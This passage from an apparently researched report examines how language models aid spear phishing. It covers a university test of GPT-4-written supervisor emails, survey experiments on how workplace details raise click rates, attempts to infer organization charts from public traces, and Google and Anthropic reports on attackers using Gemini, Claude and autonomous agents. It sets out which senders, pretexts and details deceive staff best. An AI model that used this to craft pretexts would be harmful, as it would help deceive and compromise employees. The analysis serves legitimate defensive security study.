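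The intended recipient would recognize some of those inventions as false, but not all. They might believe in a made-up gallery or event organizer, because they have no reason to know every one. They would probably recognize a made-up project in their own department as false, and an attacker posing as a colleague has to mention things of that kind.

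## A test of organization-specific messages at a large university

Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing*, tested messages that appeared to come from a colleague. They worked with a large public university in the United States that had about 9,000 employees and just under 35,000 students. Some of the test emails appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor, and GPT-4 wrote several of them. A journal version, *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, followed in 2025.

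### Eleven months of test emails

The university's cyber operations team sends staff simulated phishing emails every month. The study covers more than 20 of these emails, sent from January to November 2023. The team wrote the January to September emails without the researchers. People also wrote the October emails, with advice from the researchers, and GPT-4 wrote the November emails.

As in Braunschweig, the emails were part of the employer's own security exercises, so the recipients had not signed up for a study. The researchers saw only anonymized results. The software recorded who opened an email, who clicked the link and, in most months, who then entered data such as a password. It did not store what they entered. Entering a password is a better measure of harm than a click because it would give a real attacker access to the account.

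Click rates varied widely with the subject and the apparent sender. They were lowest in August, at 2.3 percent, when the emails were about password resets and payment details. In July, the rate was only 4.0 percent for emails that appeared to come from an internal IT support account, so an internal sender did not guarantee a high click rate. In October, about half the staff received a message in their supervisor's name, and the overall rate reached 26.6 percent.

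The cyber operations team had suggested supervisors because it had seen that criminals who took over a manager's mailbox tended to write to recent contacts, especially the manager's direct reports. One such attack in early 2023 affected seven accounts and took more than 2,000 hours of staff time to clean up, at an estimated cost of $73,500.

### What the model knew about the university

In November, GPT-4 wrote two versions of a supervisor's message about an end-of-year party. One greeted the recipient by first name and the other the whole team. GPT-4 also wrote an announcement about new food options, which came from a university account that recipients would not know personally.

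The prompts for the party messages gave GPT-4 only the topic, the relationship between sender and recipient, and a friendly, mildly informal tone. GPT-4 had no organization chart, internal documents or samples of real emails. The cyber operations team supplied the names and knew who supervised whom. For the food announcement, GPT-4 used the university's public dining page as a guide to style.

Galiopoulos and colleagues say the party messages used "internal information" and the food announcement used "external information". The internal information consisted of reporting lines that came from the university, so the experiment measured the use of a small amount of insider knowledge, not its reconstruction. The food announcement came closest to reconstruction, because the model imitated an organization's style from a public page.

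The researchers also assumed that the attacker had taken over an employee's mailbox. The university labels emails from outside as external, but a message from a supervisor's real account would not carry that label. An outsider who correctly guessed the supervisor's name would still have to explain why the message came from an outside address.

### Clicks and entered data

The October and November emails had the following results:

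| Apparent sender and topic | Writer | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, pictures for a presentation | Person | 4,539 | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| Human resources, contact details | Person | 4,317 | 15.1% | 6.8% |
| Supervisor, party, greeting by name | GPT-4 | 3,022 | 20.1% | 9.8% |
| Supervisor, party, greeting to the team | GPT-4 | 3,048 | 25.6% | 10.2% |
| University account, food options | GPT-4 | 2,925 | 4.0% | 0.2% |

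Overall, 7.3 percent of recipients entered data after a human-written email and 6.8 percent after one written by GPT-4. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of email could be about equally effective, but these averages combine emails with different topics, senders and requests.

Even the supervisor messages are hard to compare. The human-written one had a higher click rate than GPT-4's two versions combined (37 against 23 percent), but fewer recipients entered data (7.7 against 10.0 percent). Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Of the people who clicked, 21 percent entered data after the human-written message and 44 percent after GPT-4's. Click rates alone would therefore have made the human-written message look more dangerous, even though GPT-4's led a larger share of recipients to enter data. Perhaps many people clicked the human-written message to find out which pictures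 their supervisor meant and then realized they had none, while anyone could respond to GPT-4's request for party suggestions.

In the journal version, the researchers compared GPT-4 with a communications professional in three scenarios, with 9,129 recipients. They found the model's emails as effective as the professional's and in some cases more so. Again the prompts contained no internal facts, and the cyber operations team supplied the names, sender relationships and topics. This supports the claim that a model can write such emails about as well as a professional once someone else has chosen the apparent sender, the recipient and the topic.

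### How much did internal information matter?

People were about 49 times as likely to enter data after a party message as after the food announcement. Galiopoulos and colleagues treat this as clear evidence that internal information makes such emails more effective. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of security research, repeats the claim and singles out emails "leveraging internal organizational information" for their high success rate.

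The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the emails also differed in sender, topic and request. Employees have a reason to answer their supervisor, but they can ignore a menu without consequences and may find it odd to have to log in to read one. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to send the same announcement to some employees in a supervisor's name and to others in the name of an unfamiliar office.

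The human resources email from October suggests that knowing recipients' supervisors was not essential. It made an urgent request that the department had an obvious reason to make, and it persuaded 6.8 percent to enter data, close to the 7.7 percent for the supervisor's message sent that month. The email did address recipients by first name, but nearly every large employer has a human resources department.

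The two party messages allow a closer comparison because they shared a topic, month and kind of sender. The version that greeted the whole team got 5.5 percentage points more clicks than the one that used the recipient's name (95 percent interval about 3 to 8 points). The share who entered data was nearly identical. A supervisor collecting party ideas would normally write to everyone, so the less personal greeting may have fitted the occasion better. The rest of the wording may have differed too, but the result suggests that adding personal details does not always make a message more effective.

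The researchers also looked at the 646 people who had entered data in October and then received training. In November, 97 of the 430 who got a party message (23 percent) entered data again. None of the 216 who got the food announcement clicked, although about nine would have at the general rate. Galiopoulos and colleagues see the 23 percent as a sign that training needs to improve, but without a similar untrained group, there is no way to tell whether the training helped. The contrast between the two messages is more informative because it shows that people who had just been caught still often trusted a message that appeared to come from their supervisor, even though they ignored one from an unfamiliar office.

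For the journal version, 34 employees who had entered data answered a questionnaire about why. The main reasons were who the sender was, how relevant the email seemed and how urgent it sounded. Vocabulary and layout were not among them, but people may not notice wording that looks normal. The questionnaire went only to people who had been deceived, so it cannot show what made others suspicious.

### Adding workplace details one step at a time

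*Engineered Persuasion*, the survey of workplace messages by Jerson Francia and three colleagues at Brigham Young University, varied how much information the model had. The team recruited 180 working adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. Each participant provided their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a short description of a project the two shared.

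GPT-4o then wrote eight messages for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail:

- At level 1, the model knew only the employer.
- At level 2, it also knew the participant's name and job title.
- At level 3, it also knew the participant's responsibilities.
- At level 4, it also knew the coworker's name and the shared project.

Participants read the messages in random order within the survey, not as emails at work, and knew that they were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each message was from 0 to 100 and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

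The average rating rose from 56.6 at level 1, where the model had only the employer's name, to 64.3 at level 4. The share of messages whose link participants said they would open rose from 32 to 43 percent. The largest increase came from adding the coworker and the project, although the intermediate steps were too small for the survey to rank reliably. Job titles and responsibilities, which many people publish on professional profiles, made a smaller difference.

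People supplied the inside facts, as they did at the university, so the survey does not show whether a model could have found them. An outsider might get a coworker's name from a staff page, but would find it harder to learn what two people are currently doing together.

The apparent sender also seemed to matter when the model had the same types of facts. In 300 of the 358 level 4 messages, GPT-4o invented a named person who mentioned the participant's real coworker. The published percentages imply that participants would have opened the link in 142 of those 300 messages (47 percent), but in only 12 of the other 58 (21 percent). Because the model chose the sender, the two sets may differ in other ways. Still, the gap is larger than the one between level 1 and level 4, which suggests that how a message uses a fact can matter as much as whether the model has it.

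More detail may also have made people less likely to report the message. Among participants' choices other than opening the link, reporting fell from 37 percent at level 1 to 28 percent at level 4, while deletion rose from 14 to 20 percent. When an employee deletes a message without reporting it, the organization doesn't learn of the attempt from that employee, and the attacker can try the next person.

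### Tone, channel and the usual way of asking

Participants also explained what made their highest-rated and lowest-rated messages convincing or suspicious. Their comments are the best evidence in either study about document conventions, including how requests normally arrive.

Participants commented on style (tone, clarity and formatting) in 46 percent of usable answers, as often as on personal relevance. Slightly more than half of these comments were negative. One participant trusted a message because its casual tone was "typical of our office", while another rejected one as "way too white collar" for the people they dealt with. Stock politeness made some participants suspicious. No single style was generally convincing, so an impostor would need to know how people at that workplace write.

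Participants objected more consistently to the use of email. Of 62 comments on whether it was the right medium, 58 were negative. Participants said they would have expected a phone call or looked for the document in the company's chat system. About three-quarters of the comments on the requested action were also negative, and one participant noted that staff at their workplace were never asked by email to update their own accounts. A message could therefore name the right coworker and project but still contain a request that nobody there would make in that way.

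*Engineered Persuasion* concludes that a model may be unable to infer reliably which channel or request format is normal in a given workplace. The survey supports this only indirectly, because GPT-4o had no material from which to infer those norms. The survey also included no genuine workplace messages, so it cannot show how often participants would have found similar faults in them.

### What vocabulary and document format add

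No published study appears to isolate the effect of an organization's own jargon or document format. The university experiment changed the sender and the topic together, and *Engineered Persuasion* changed the number of facts about the recipient. The food announcement imitated the style of a public page, but nobody received the same announcement in a different style, so its failure is weak evidence about whether that style helps.

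Older experiments come closer to testing the effect of format. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Tailored Phishing Techniques in Industry and Academia* (2020), Burda, Chotza and colleagues sent tailored phishing emails to 747 employees of a university and an international consultancy. They modeled the delivery of some attacks on established ways of notifying users, and found that this could make an attack up to three times as successful. Standard persuasion techniques mattered much less once an email was highly tailored. A familiar form of delivery may therefore add something that a good story does not, but the experiment did not test the effect of using an organization's own vocabulary or document layout. In the thesis *Let the weakest link fail, but gracefully* (2024), Burda still described the effects of manipulating information relevant to the target as unexplored.

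Laboratory studies have also found that an email's general appearance affects how people judge it. *How persuasive is phishing email?* (Williams and Polage, 2018) asked participants to judge 20 emails and found that authentic design cues significantly affected their judgments. *Deceit and Deception*, an earlier user study, found that graphic design can make both genuine and fake messages more trusted, but that the strength of the story limits the effect. *phishing and genuine emails*, a research summary from the security company CybSafe, describes participants who relied on legal disclaimers and visual quality, neither of which reliably shows that an email is genuine. These studies concern whether an email looks professional in general. An organization's own conventions may look quite unprofessional, so an outsider who sends a more polished email could stand out.

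*MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security, cites evidence that employees who often receive email from outside are less likely to suspect an external message. Internal vocabulary might matter little to such employees, but much more to staff in a department that gets email only from colleagues.

There is also evidence that attackers can succeed without organization-specific language. Galiopoulos and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Grant Ho and others, based on 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organizations. It found that most attackers who had taken over an employee's account sent generic phishing messages, although they could have tailored them, and many still took over more accounts. A trusted address often seems to be enough to steal passwords. Organization-specific vocabulary may still help an attacker without such an address, who has to earn trust through the message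 itself.

An experiment could settle this by keeping the sender, topic and request the same and varying only the language and format. One group of employees would receive the request in ordinary English with a plain layout. A second would receive it with the vocabulary and layout that a model had inferred from public traces, and a third with the real ones, supplied by the organization. The difference between the real and plain versions would show how much these conventions help an impostor. The difference between the inferred and plain versions would show how much reconstructing them helps an outsider, and this difference could be negative if the model guessed wrong.

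To separate the effect of vocabulary from that of format, the researchers would test every combination of vocabulary and format versions. If 10 percent of people entered data after the plain version, the researchers would need about 1,800 people for each vocabulary version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 13 percent. The university's workforce is large enough to provide the total of roughly 5,300 people, and the same people could be used to compare formats. The researchers should also count how many employees report each version.

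The size of the effect probably depends on the request. Both studies used single messages that asked for something small, and a party invitation follows almost no official format. A change to a supplier's bank details might require a reference number, a particular form and a second person's approval, and the employee handling it might ask questions. An impostor who doesn't know the usual procedure has many more chances to make a mistake with that request.

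## Attempts to reconstruct a company's structure with language models

In the workplace experiments, the university and the survey participants supplied the names and reporting lines, which an outsider would have to infer. No published study appears to have had a language model draw a real company's organization chart from public traces and then compared it with the true one. The available evidence covers only parts of that task. It includes work on the separate inferences, much of it older than today's language models, a security company's demonstration without a reported accuracy check, and a simulation in which the researchers knew the truth but the agent read no public traces.

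### The inferences behind a chart

To reconstruct an organization chart, a model has to decide which records concern the same person before it can work out levels (who is senior to whom) or reporting lines (who answers to whom). A conference biography and a staff profile may share a name but describe two people. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested a harder version of this problem in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, so about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. It mostly gave no answer for the rest. Most pseudonymous users would be harder to find, because the users in this test had openly disclosed their identities.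 Company staff usually appear online under their real names, which makes matching easier.

Records that refer to the same company also have to be matched. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) used language models to extract relationships between organizations from public documents, but could not remove every duplicate because there is no standard definition of what counts as one organization. For the same reason, it can be unclear whether someone whose profile names a subsidiary belongs on the parent company's chart.

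Job titles are the most obvious clue to seniority. *Rebuilding Startups* (2026), a study of remote work, sorted titles into levels by looking for keywords that signal authority. But people describe their jobs in many ways. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) analyzed the online résumés of about seven million employees at more than 3,100 listed US companies. The average company had 1,033 different titles, which the study merged into 259 roles. The same word can also indicate different ranks. When the study ranked everyone at the investment bank Jefferies, most people with "associate" in their title were in the eighth layer from the bottom, but when it ranked only the investment bankers, associates were in the third.

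Ewens and Giroud ranked jobs by how people moved between them. If many employees go from one job to another and few go back, the second job is probably more senior. Jobs that people often move between in both directions probably belong to the same layer. They found that the average company had ten layers, but in another version of the paper, with more companies and résumés, they put the average at six. Errors about individual companies matter more to an attacker, who needs to be right about a particular one, than to an economist comparing thousands.

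Job titles alone do not show who reports to whom, since a company may have five directors and forty managers. Social connections can help. *Organization Mining Using Online Social Networks* (Fire, Puzis and Elovici, 2013) mapped Facebook friendships among the employees of six technology companies. Of the 20 employees at each company who were the fewest friendship steps away from everyone else, an average of 76 percent were managers, compared with 31 percent of all the employees whose positions the researchers could identify. At one of the two smallest companies, however, the figures were 30 and 24 percent, so the method hardly helped there. The researchers also divided each network into clusters, many of which matched a division or a regional office, though one was a company's amateur sports team.

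Being well connected is also different from being senior. *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (2014) ranked Enron's employees by several measures of how central they were in the company's email network. Only two of the main executives ranked in the top ten on any measure.

In *Organizational Chart Inference*, Zhang, Yu and Lv (2015) tried to reconstruct Microsoft's June 2014 organizational chart from activity on the company's internal social network, such as who followed whom and who replied to whose posts. They compared the result with the real chart. Their method correctly identified everyone in the top two levels and put 68 percent of all employees at the right level. Of the 100 reporting lines it predicted with the highest confidence, 87 were correct, compared with 44 for a simpler method that counted shared contacts.

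An outsider using the same method would probably do worse, because the data came from inside the company and the researchers set the assumed depth of the chart to the value that best matched the real one. However, the method did not use job titles or the text of posts, and a language model could use both.

A model can fill the remaining gaps with what is usual in the sector. Its training data presumably includes many descriptions of how manufacturers, hospitals and banks are organized, so it can infer that a factory has a plant manager and someone who runs purchasing. This general knowledge is probably the biggest difference between a language model and the older methods. It should work best where careers follow a standard ladder, as in investment banking. But Ewens and Giroud found that the number of management layers varies substantially even among companies in the same industry. The model's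 guesses describe a typical company, and unless the chart marks its sources, a reader cannot tell them from facts the model found.

Recruiters have legitimate reasons to want such charts. In *xbench*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) worked with professional headhunters to decide which recruitment tasks AI could do. They judged that AI could search for candidates and map relationships between people, but could not yet analyze a company's organizational structure. They did not test that last task, though they thought it could be scored. Their judgment of what AI could do dates from mid-2025 and may no longer hold.

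### Trend Micro's 30-minute demonstration

*From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes* describes a prototype that profiles a company's leadership team from its members' public LinkedIn activity. Huq and Sancho, who wrote the paper, are researchers at the security company Trend Micro. One person built the prototype in just over 24 hours, and it can turn public posts into personalized phishing pages in under 30 minutes.

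The prototype produced a report on the company, a hierarchy of its leaders, and a profile of each leader's role, expertise and professional interests. It then suggested topics that would appeal to each person and wrote sample emails. The researchers also made a website for a fictitious security product to accompany the emails.

The demonstration covered only directors, vice presidents and top executives. Senior people are the easiest to place in an organizational chart, because they tend to have detailed profiles and companies announce their appointments. The top levels were also the easiest part of Microsoft's chart to infer. Many of the employees who process invoices or reset passwords are at lower levels, where less public information is available.

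Huq and Sancho call the hierarchy "perceived" because it came from job titles and roles. They describe it as arranging people by level and do not say that it showed who reported to whom. Their example target was their own employer, Trend Micro, so they could presumably have compared the hierarchy with the company's real structure, but they do not report doing so. The half hour therefore measures only how fast the prototype produces a hierarchy, which could be right or wrong. They also give no accuracy figures for the individual profiles and do not report sending the emails to anyone.

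Trend Micro also writes that such work would once have taken many hours. This is plausible, but the company did not time a person doing it. It sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if readers find the result alarming. Its article acknowledges that the technique is not new and presents the speed and ease of the work as the important change.

The sales messages in the example purported to come from an outside supplier. The hierarchy helped match each message to the recipient's apparent authority. Because nobody had to pose as a colleague, the demonstration did not require knowledge of Trend Micro's internal vocabulary or purchase approval procedures.

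Other researchers have checked what their systems inferred about people. For *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), reviewers checked every fact that AI models collected about 30 consenting computer scientists. In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) asked participants to check their own profiles. The system scored 97.3 percent on facts extracted from their social media pages, using a measure that counts both wrong and missing facts. Participants rated its inferences about them 4.73 out of 5 on average.

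Those inferences included each person's level of access within their organization, which comes close to organizational insider knowledge. But the average also covers traits such as interests and communication style, so it does not show how accurate the system was about access. Participants can confirm statements about their own jobs, but checking an organization chart that covers dozens of their colleagues would require help from the organization, or at least from many people in it.

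### An agent that questions simulated employees

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that recovers undocumented knowledge, using simulated companies about which the researchers knew everything. The purpose was legitimate, since companies often lose track of what their own data mean. The agent had to describe a data table, explaining what each column contained and how the columns were related.

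The companies had 20, 75 or 200 employees, all played by a language model. At the start, one employee knew everything about the table. The researchers then used a mathematical model of how diseases spread to pass individual facts through the company, so other employees might know a few columns or none. The agent started by questioning someone at the bottom of the hierarchy, then moved on to people the employees recommended.

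The agent's final description mentioned every column in 820 of 864 runs, or 94.9 percent. Zuin and colleagues call this "full-knowledge recall". In the other 44 runs, it mentioned about 77 percent of the columns on average. This test is easy to pass, because the agent knew the table's name and columns from the start, and a description can mention a column while explaining it badly. The researchers also had a language model compare the descriptions with the originals. It gave them an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.65 for coherence.

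The agent also rated its own work at 7.43 out of 10 on average. When the researchers showed it the true description, its rating of the same work fell to 6.75. A model that assesses its own reconstruction without ground truth may therefore overrate it.

The agent spoke to the one fully informed employee in only about 30 percent of runs, and the quality of its descriptions hardly depended on whether it did. It could usually piece the information together from people who each knew a little. This resembles what Mitnick called information mining, and suggests that a model could combine such pieces of information.

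The agent's task still differed from reconstruction, because it received the formal hierarchy at the start instead of having to infer it, and learned the rest by asking insiders. In the companies with 200 employees, it made 36 contacts on average, counting repeat conversations. The study did not test whether employees would become suspicious, whereas Winkler and Dealy's testers risked exposure with every call. The 94.9 percent figure also does not measure the accuracy of Trend Micro's hierarchy. Neither project tested whether AI can reconstruct a company's structure in half an hour with 95 percent accuracy, as combining their headline figures might suggest.

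### A plausible chart that is wrong

Suppose that a model tries to work out who handles payments for the second plant at Harrow Pumps, the invented company with 300 employees. It finds the names of the chief executive, the finance director and the plant manager, all correct. It also finds three less reliable traces:

| Public trace | What the model infers | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| A profile that lists someone as purchasing manager | The purchasing manager approves the building contractor's bills | This person left last year, and the finance director took over the approvals |
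| The title "Vice President, Projects" | The vice president is the plant manager's boss | The title is meant to impress customers, and its holder manages nobody |
| A plant accountant's profile that mentions working for the plant manager | The accountant reports only to the plant manager | The accountant also reports to the finance director, who decides on payments |

The resulting chart runs from the chief executive to the vice president, then to the plant manager and the accountant. A purchasing manager, placed to one side, approves the bills. The chart looks convincing because everyone has one boss, the titles become more senior toward the top, and many manufacturers are organized this way.

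Checking the chart against its sources would not reveal the problem, because the old profile does name a purchasing manager. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* compared a random sample of 50 relationships with the articles they came from, and advised readers to do the same for any important link. This check catches a model's misreadings but not outdated sources. Dual reporting lines are a problem of format as well as evidence, because a chart that allows each person only one boss cannot show the accountant's position correctly. Zhang and colleagues' method had the same restriction.

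Outdated profiles are likely to be common. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a finding by the consulting firm Korn Ferry that about 41 percent of employees said their company had cut management layers in the previous year. In Ewens and Giroud's résumé data, only 18 percent of companies changed their number of layers between 2016 and 2023. The two findings measure different things, and a company can remove many managers without losing an entire layer. An old chart may therefore still show roughly the right structure while listing people who have left or changed roles.

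### When errors protect the target

Extra detail can hurt an attacker when it is wrong. An impostor who trusted the Harrow Pumps chart might write to the accountant as the vice president and ask about a payment, which the accountant would find odd because the vice president has nothing to do with payments. An impostor who knew only the finance director's name, and assumed that finance directors deal with payments, would make a more believable request.

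A pretext depends only on the details it uses, so the rest of a reconstructed organization chart can contain errors without affecting it. Suppose a chart has 40 reporting lines, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being right. About eight will be wrong, and the chance that the whole chart is correct is roughly one in 7,500. But a pretext that relies on one line still has an 80 percent chance of being right, and one that relies on three has a 51 percent chance. In practice, errors tend to occur together, because one manager's departure can make several lines wrong, so some parts of a chart are more reliable than the average suggests and others are much less so.

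An attacker may also be able to tell which parts of a reconstruction to trust. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues had a system match Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles and give each match a confidence score. When they accepted only the most confident matches, the system found 45 percent of the true matches, and 99 percent of the matches they accepted were correct. Nobody seems to have tested whether models' confidence scores are as reliable for reporting lines. If they are, an attacker could use the few reliable details and stay vague about the rest.

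An error in the reconstructed chart exposes a false request only if the recipient recognizes it. The plant accountant knows who decides on payments, but a clerk who started last week may not, and in a large company most people know little about reporting lines in other departments. Employees with two bosses may be especially unlikely to notice, because they are used to requests from more than one manager. Dual reporting could therefore cause an error in the chart and also make the resulting request seem normal.

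An employee who notices a mistake may still take it for a colleague's slip. If the employee replies with a correction, as two students did in Maroni's trial, the reply could give the attacker the right name or reporting line for the next attempt.

Errors in a reconstructed organization chart probably protect an organization most when a request takes several steps, such as a change to a supplier's bank details, because the impostor then has to rely on more of the chart. No published experiment appears to have varied the number of wrong organizational details in a message, so the size of this protection is unknown.

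## What Google and Anthropic have seen attackers do

Some spies and criminals use Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and both companies publish reports on the misuse they find. According to these reports, attackers ask the models how organizations are structured. The published cases include little information about whether the answers were correct, or whether knowing an organization's structure helped anyone deceive its staff.

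### Google's first report in the series

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and propagandists, found in January 2025 that they were using AI mainly to save time. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on November 5, reported that some attackers were now using malware that queries a language model while it runs. Four more editions followed over the next twelve months.

That change concerned software, and the same report's examples of deception were more ordinary. UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, had Gemini write messages for its victims, some of them in Spanish. (Security companies give names like this to the groups they follow.) The group often uses computer maintenance as a pretext, which suits almost any workplace and requires little inside knowledge. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group, often sent phishing emails from hijacked corporate accounts.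 A real account makes an email credible without any reconstructed insider knowledge, and the group used Gemini for help with malware instead.

Google also read advertisements for illicit AI tools on English- and Russian-language criminal forums. Sellers promised that almost every notable tool would support phishing, and some offered help researching targets. The advertisements are evidence of what sellers think criminals want, but not of how well the tools work.

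### Four groups that researched their targets

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last three months of 2025. Google wrote that it had now seen "direct and indirect links" between requests to Gemini and real attacks. The strength of these links varies a good deal among the four groups that used Gemini to research people or organizations.

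| Group | What it asked for | What followed | Link to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 (origin unknown) | Account credentials and email addresses | Phishing against all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector | Observed: the accounts matched |
| Temp.HEX (China) | Details about individuals, some in Pakistan, and about the structure and operations of separatist organizations | The group added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign | Inferred from timing and similarity |
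| APT42 (Iran) | Official email addresses, research on business partners, and a persona to suit a target's biography | Google described no specific attack | None given |
| UNC2970 (North Korea) | Profiles of valuable targets, and information on companies, technical jobs and salaries | Google described no specific attack | Inferred from the group's habit of posing as recruiters |

The evidence is strongest for UNC6418. Google saw the group look for particular accounts and, shortly afterwards, send phishing emails to all of them, but an email address is only a small part of a pretext. Google did not describe the emails or report whether anyone fell for them, so the case links a model to the choice of targets but does not show whether the model made the deception more convincing.

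Temp.HEX used Gemini and other AI tools to collect "operational and structural data" on separatist groups in several countries. Google saw no attack that resulted directly from this research. The targets in Pakistan resemble the individuals Temp.HEX had researched, but Google did not connect them to the data on separatist groups. A state may also want to know how a separatist group works for reasons unrelated to deceiving its members.

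APT42 came closest to asking for a complete pretext. It researched potential business partners to find a believable reason to make contact. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that the target would respond to, and it used the model to translate and to explain unfamiliar phrases. Posing as a business partner requires less insider knowledge than posing as a colleague, because the attacker needs to know about the relationship between two organizations but can be vague about daily life inside either one.

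UNC2970 regularly impersonates corporate recruiters, and the information it collected fits that role. A recruiter who claims to represent a defense company should know its job titles and salaries, which job advertisements often list. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged that requests for this information are hard to distinguish from routine professional research.

In the same report, Google wrote that attackers use models to produce messages that can "mirror the professional tone of a target organization". Doing this well would require knowledge of document conventions, and none of the four cases includes an example of it.

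### Requests for departmental hierarchies

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes requests much closer to reconstruction, in which attackers asked models for detailed hierarchies of particular departments in large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources. They also asked about the companies' relationships with third parties.

Google says people in these departments have administrative privileges or access to sensitive data, which makes them worth a tailored message. Attackers also benefit from imitating these departments, as the human resources email in the American university test showed. An attacker who knows an organization's third-party relationships can work out which supplier to impersonate. At Harrow Pumps, the invented company with the new plant, the building contractor would be the obvious choice.

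This is the most direct published evidence that attackers want information about organizational structure from language models. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not name the attackers or the companies, or give the number of requests. It explained what such information makes possible but described no attack that used it. It also did not report the models' replies, so the hierarchies may have been accurate, outdated or merely typical of large companies.

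In another case in the May report, an attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a valuable target's computer and asked a language model to find photographs of the person using it. Google treats such research as preparation for a technical attack. It could also help a caller impersonate IT support, since IT staff would know which computer someone has.

Apart from their purpose, these requests are ordinary. Google found that attackers mostly use language models as other people do, to look things up and solve problems with their work.

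### From "no breakthrough" to autonomous agents

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not yet seen government-backed hackers or propagandists achieve breakthrough capabilities "that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It had noticed attackers' growing interest in using agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, for tasks such as automated spear phishing. It had no evidence that anyone had used such agents in a real attack.

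In the May edition of its AI Threat Tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a group, probably linked to China, that used agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents recorded what they learned about the targets' systems and chose their next steps on their own. Woollacott's (2026) *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* covered the September edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026). It reported that attackers had used AI agents to break into a cloud resource and then to plan, build and run a mass campaign to harvest login details, all in less than six hours. John Hultquist, Google Threat Intelligence Group's chief analyst, said it was now safe to assume that all attackers use AI in some way and have benefited from it. Mitchell's (2026) *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*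 added that the trend included spies, criminals and influence operators, and that it left defenders less time to respond.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 16, 2026) reports that agentic activity has crossed "a significant threshold". It opens by describing attackers who have moved from basic prompting to frameworks in which several agents work together.

The February statement and the later ones are compatible, because the first covers 2025 and the others mostly describe 2026. "Breakthrough" is also a loose term. Agents might use no new technique but finish in an afternoon an attack that once took a team several weeks, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is a breakthrough. Anthropic similarly found, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), that none of the cyberattacks it described depended on a technique that defenders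 had never seen, but that the labor they required had become much cheaper.

The date of the change is less certain. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* places the move toward autonomous and adaptive attacks in the months after January 2025. Anthropic documented an autonomous campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group in November 2025, three months before Google wrote that it had seen no agents in real attacks. The two companies observe different users, so if one of them reports not having seen something, that is weak evidence that nobody is doing it.

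The effect of autonomous agents on reconstruction is also uncertain. In the examples that Google and the press described, the agents attacked computer systems by looking for technical weaknesses and collecting passwords. An agent that can do this for hours could presumably also read all of a company's job advertisements, filings and staff profiles, and compare their dates to find out who has left. That would correct some of the mistakes in a reconstructed hierarchy, but it would not supply facts that the company and its staff have never published.

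### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and considers three aspects: speed, scale and depth. It gives no units for them.

In reconstruction, speed would be how quickly an attacker can work out one company's structure, scale would be how many companies the attacker can cover, and depth would be how much the attacker learns about each. Researching Harrow Pumps in ten minutes instead of a day would be a gain in speed, and researching a thousand similar firms would be a gain in scale. Only a gain in depth could include new knowledge, such as who actually approves the contractor's bills. Anthropic defines uplift by harm, so an accurate organization chart that nobody used would not count as uplift.

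GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, shows how public research can feed into a successful attack. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people who misuse AI.) The group used AI to gather information from public sources and build lists of people to phish. It targeted more than 20 organizations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defense companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its phishing platform imitated government bodies and other important targets, and the group obtained mail from at least eight organizations through a campaign against cloud email accounts.

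Here the deception worked, but it is hard to tell how much the public research contributed. The group used the lists to choose whom to approach. Anthropic did not say what the messages contained or whether they drew on any knowledge of the recipients' workplaces. The main method abused a genuine sign-in process, so victims may have trusted the familiar login page more than anything the sender appeared to know.

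Once the group had access to a mailbox, it could read insider knowledge directly instead of reconstructing it. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. For a well-equipped attacker, public traces may therefore matter mainly at the first step, before it has a stolen account.

GTG-10007 collected public material on a larger scale. Its Chinese-speaking operators, two of whom were undergraduates, ran thirteen AI agents on a schedule. The agents downloaded content from social media accounts and chosen websites, including contract postings by the US military and government. A separate automated process summarized and scored the material, then delivered digests to a portal.

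Contract postings can reveal the names of programs, offices and suppliers, so the agents were gathering material that could help reconstruct insider knowledge. Anthropic described intelligence digests but did not report that the operators turned them into organization charts or used them in a pretext. The operators also concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims in China, while much of the collection concerned foreign governments and armed forces. The case is good evidence that a small team can monitor public sources continuously, but it is no evidence that the team used what it found to deceive anyone.

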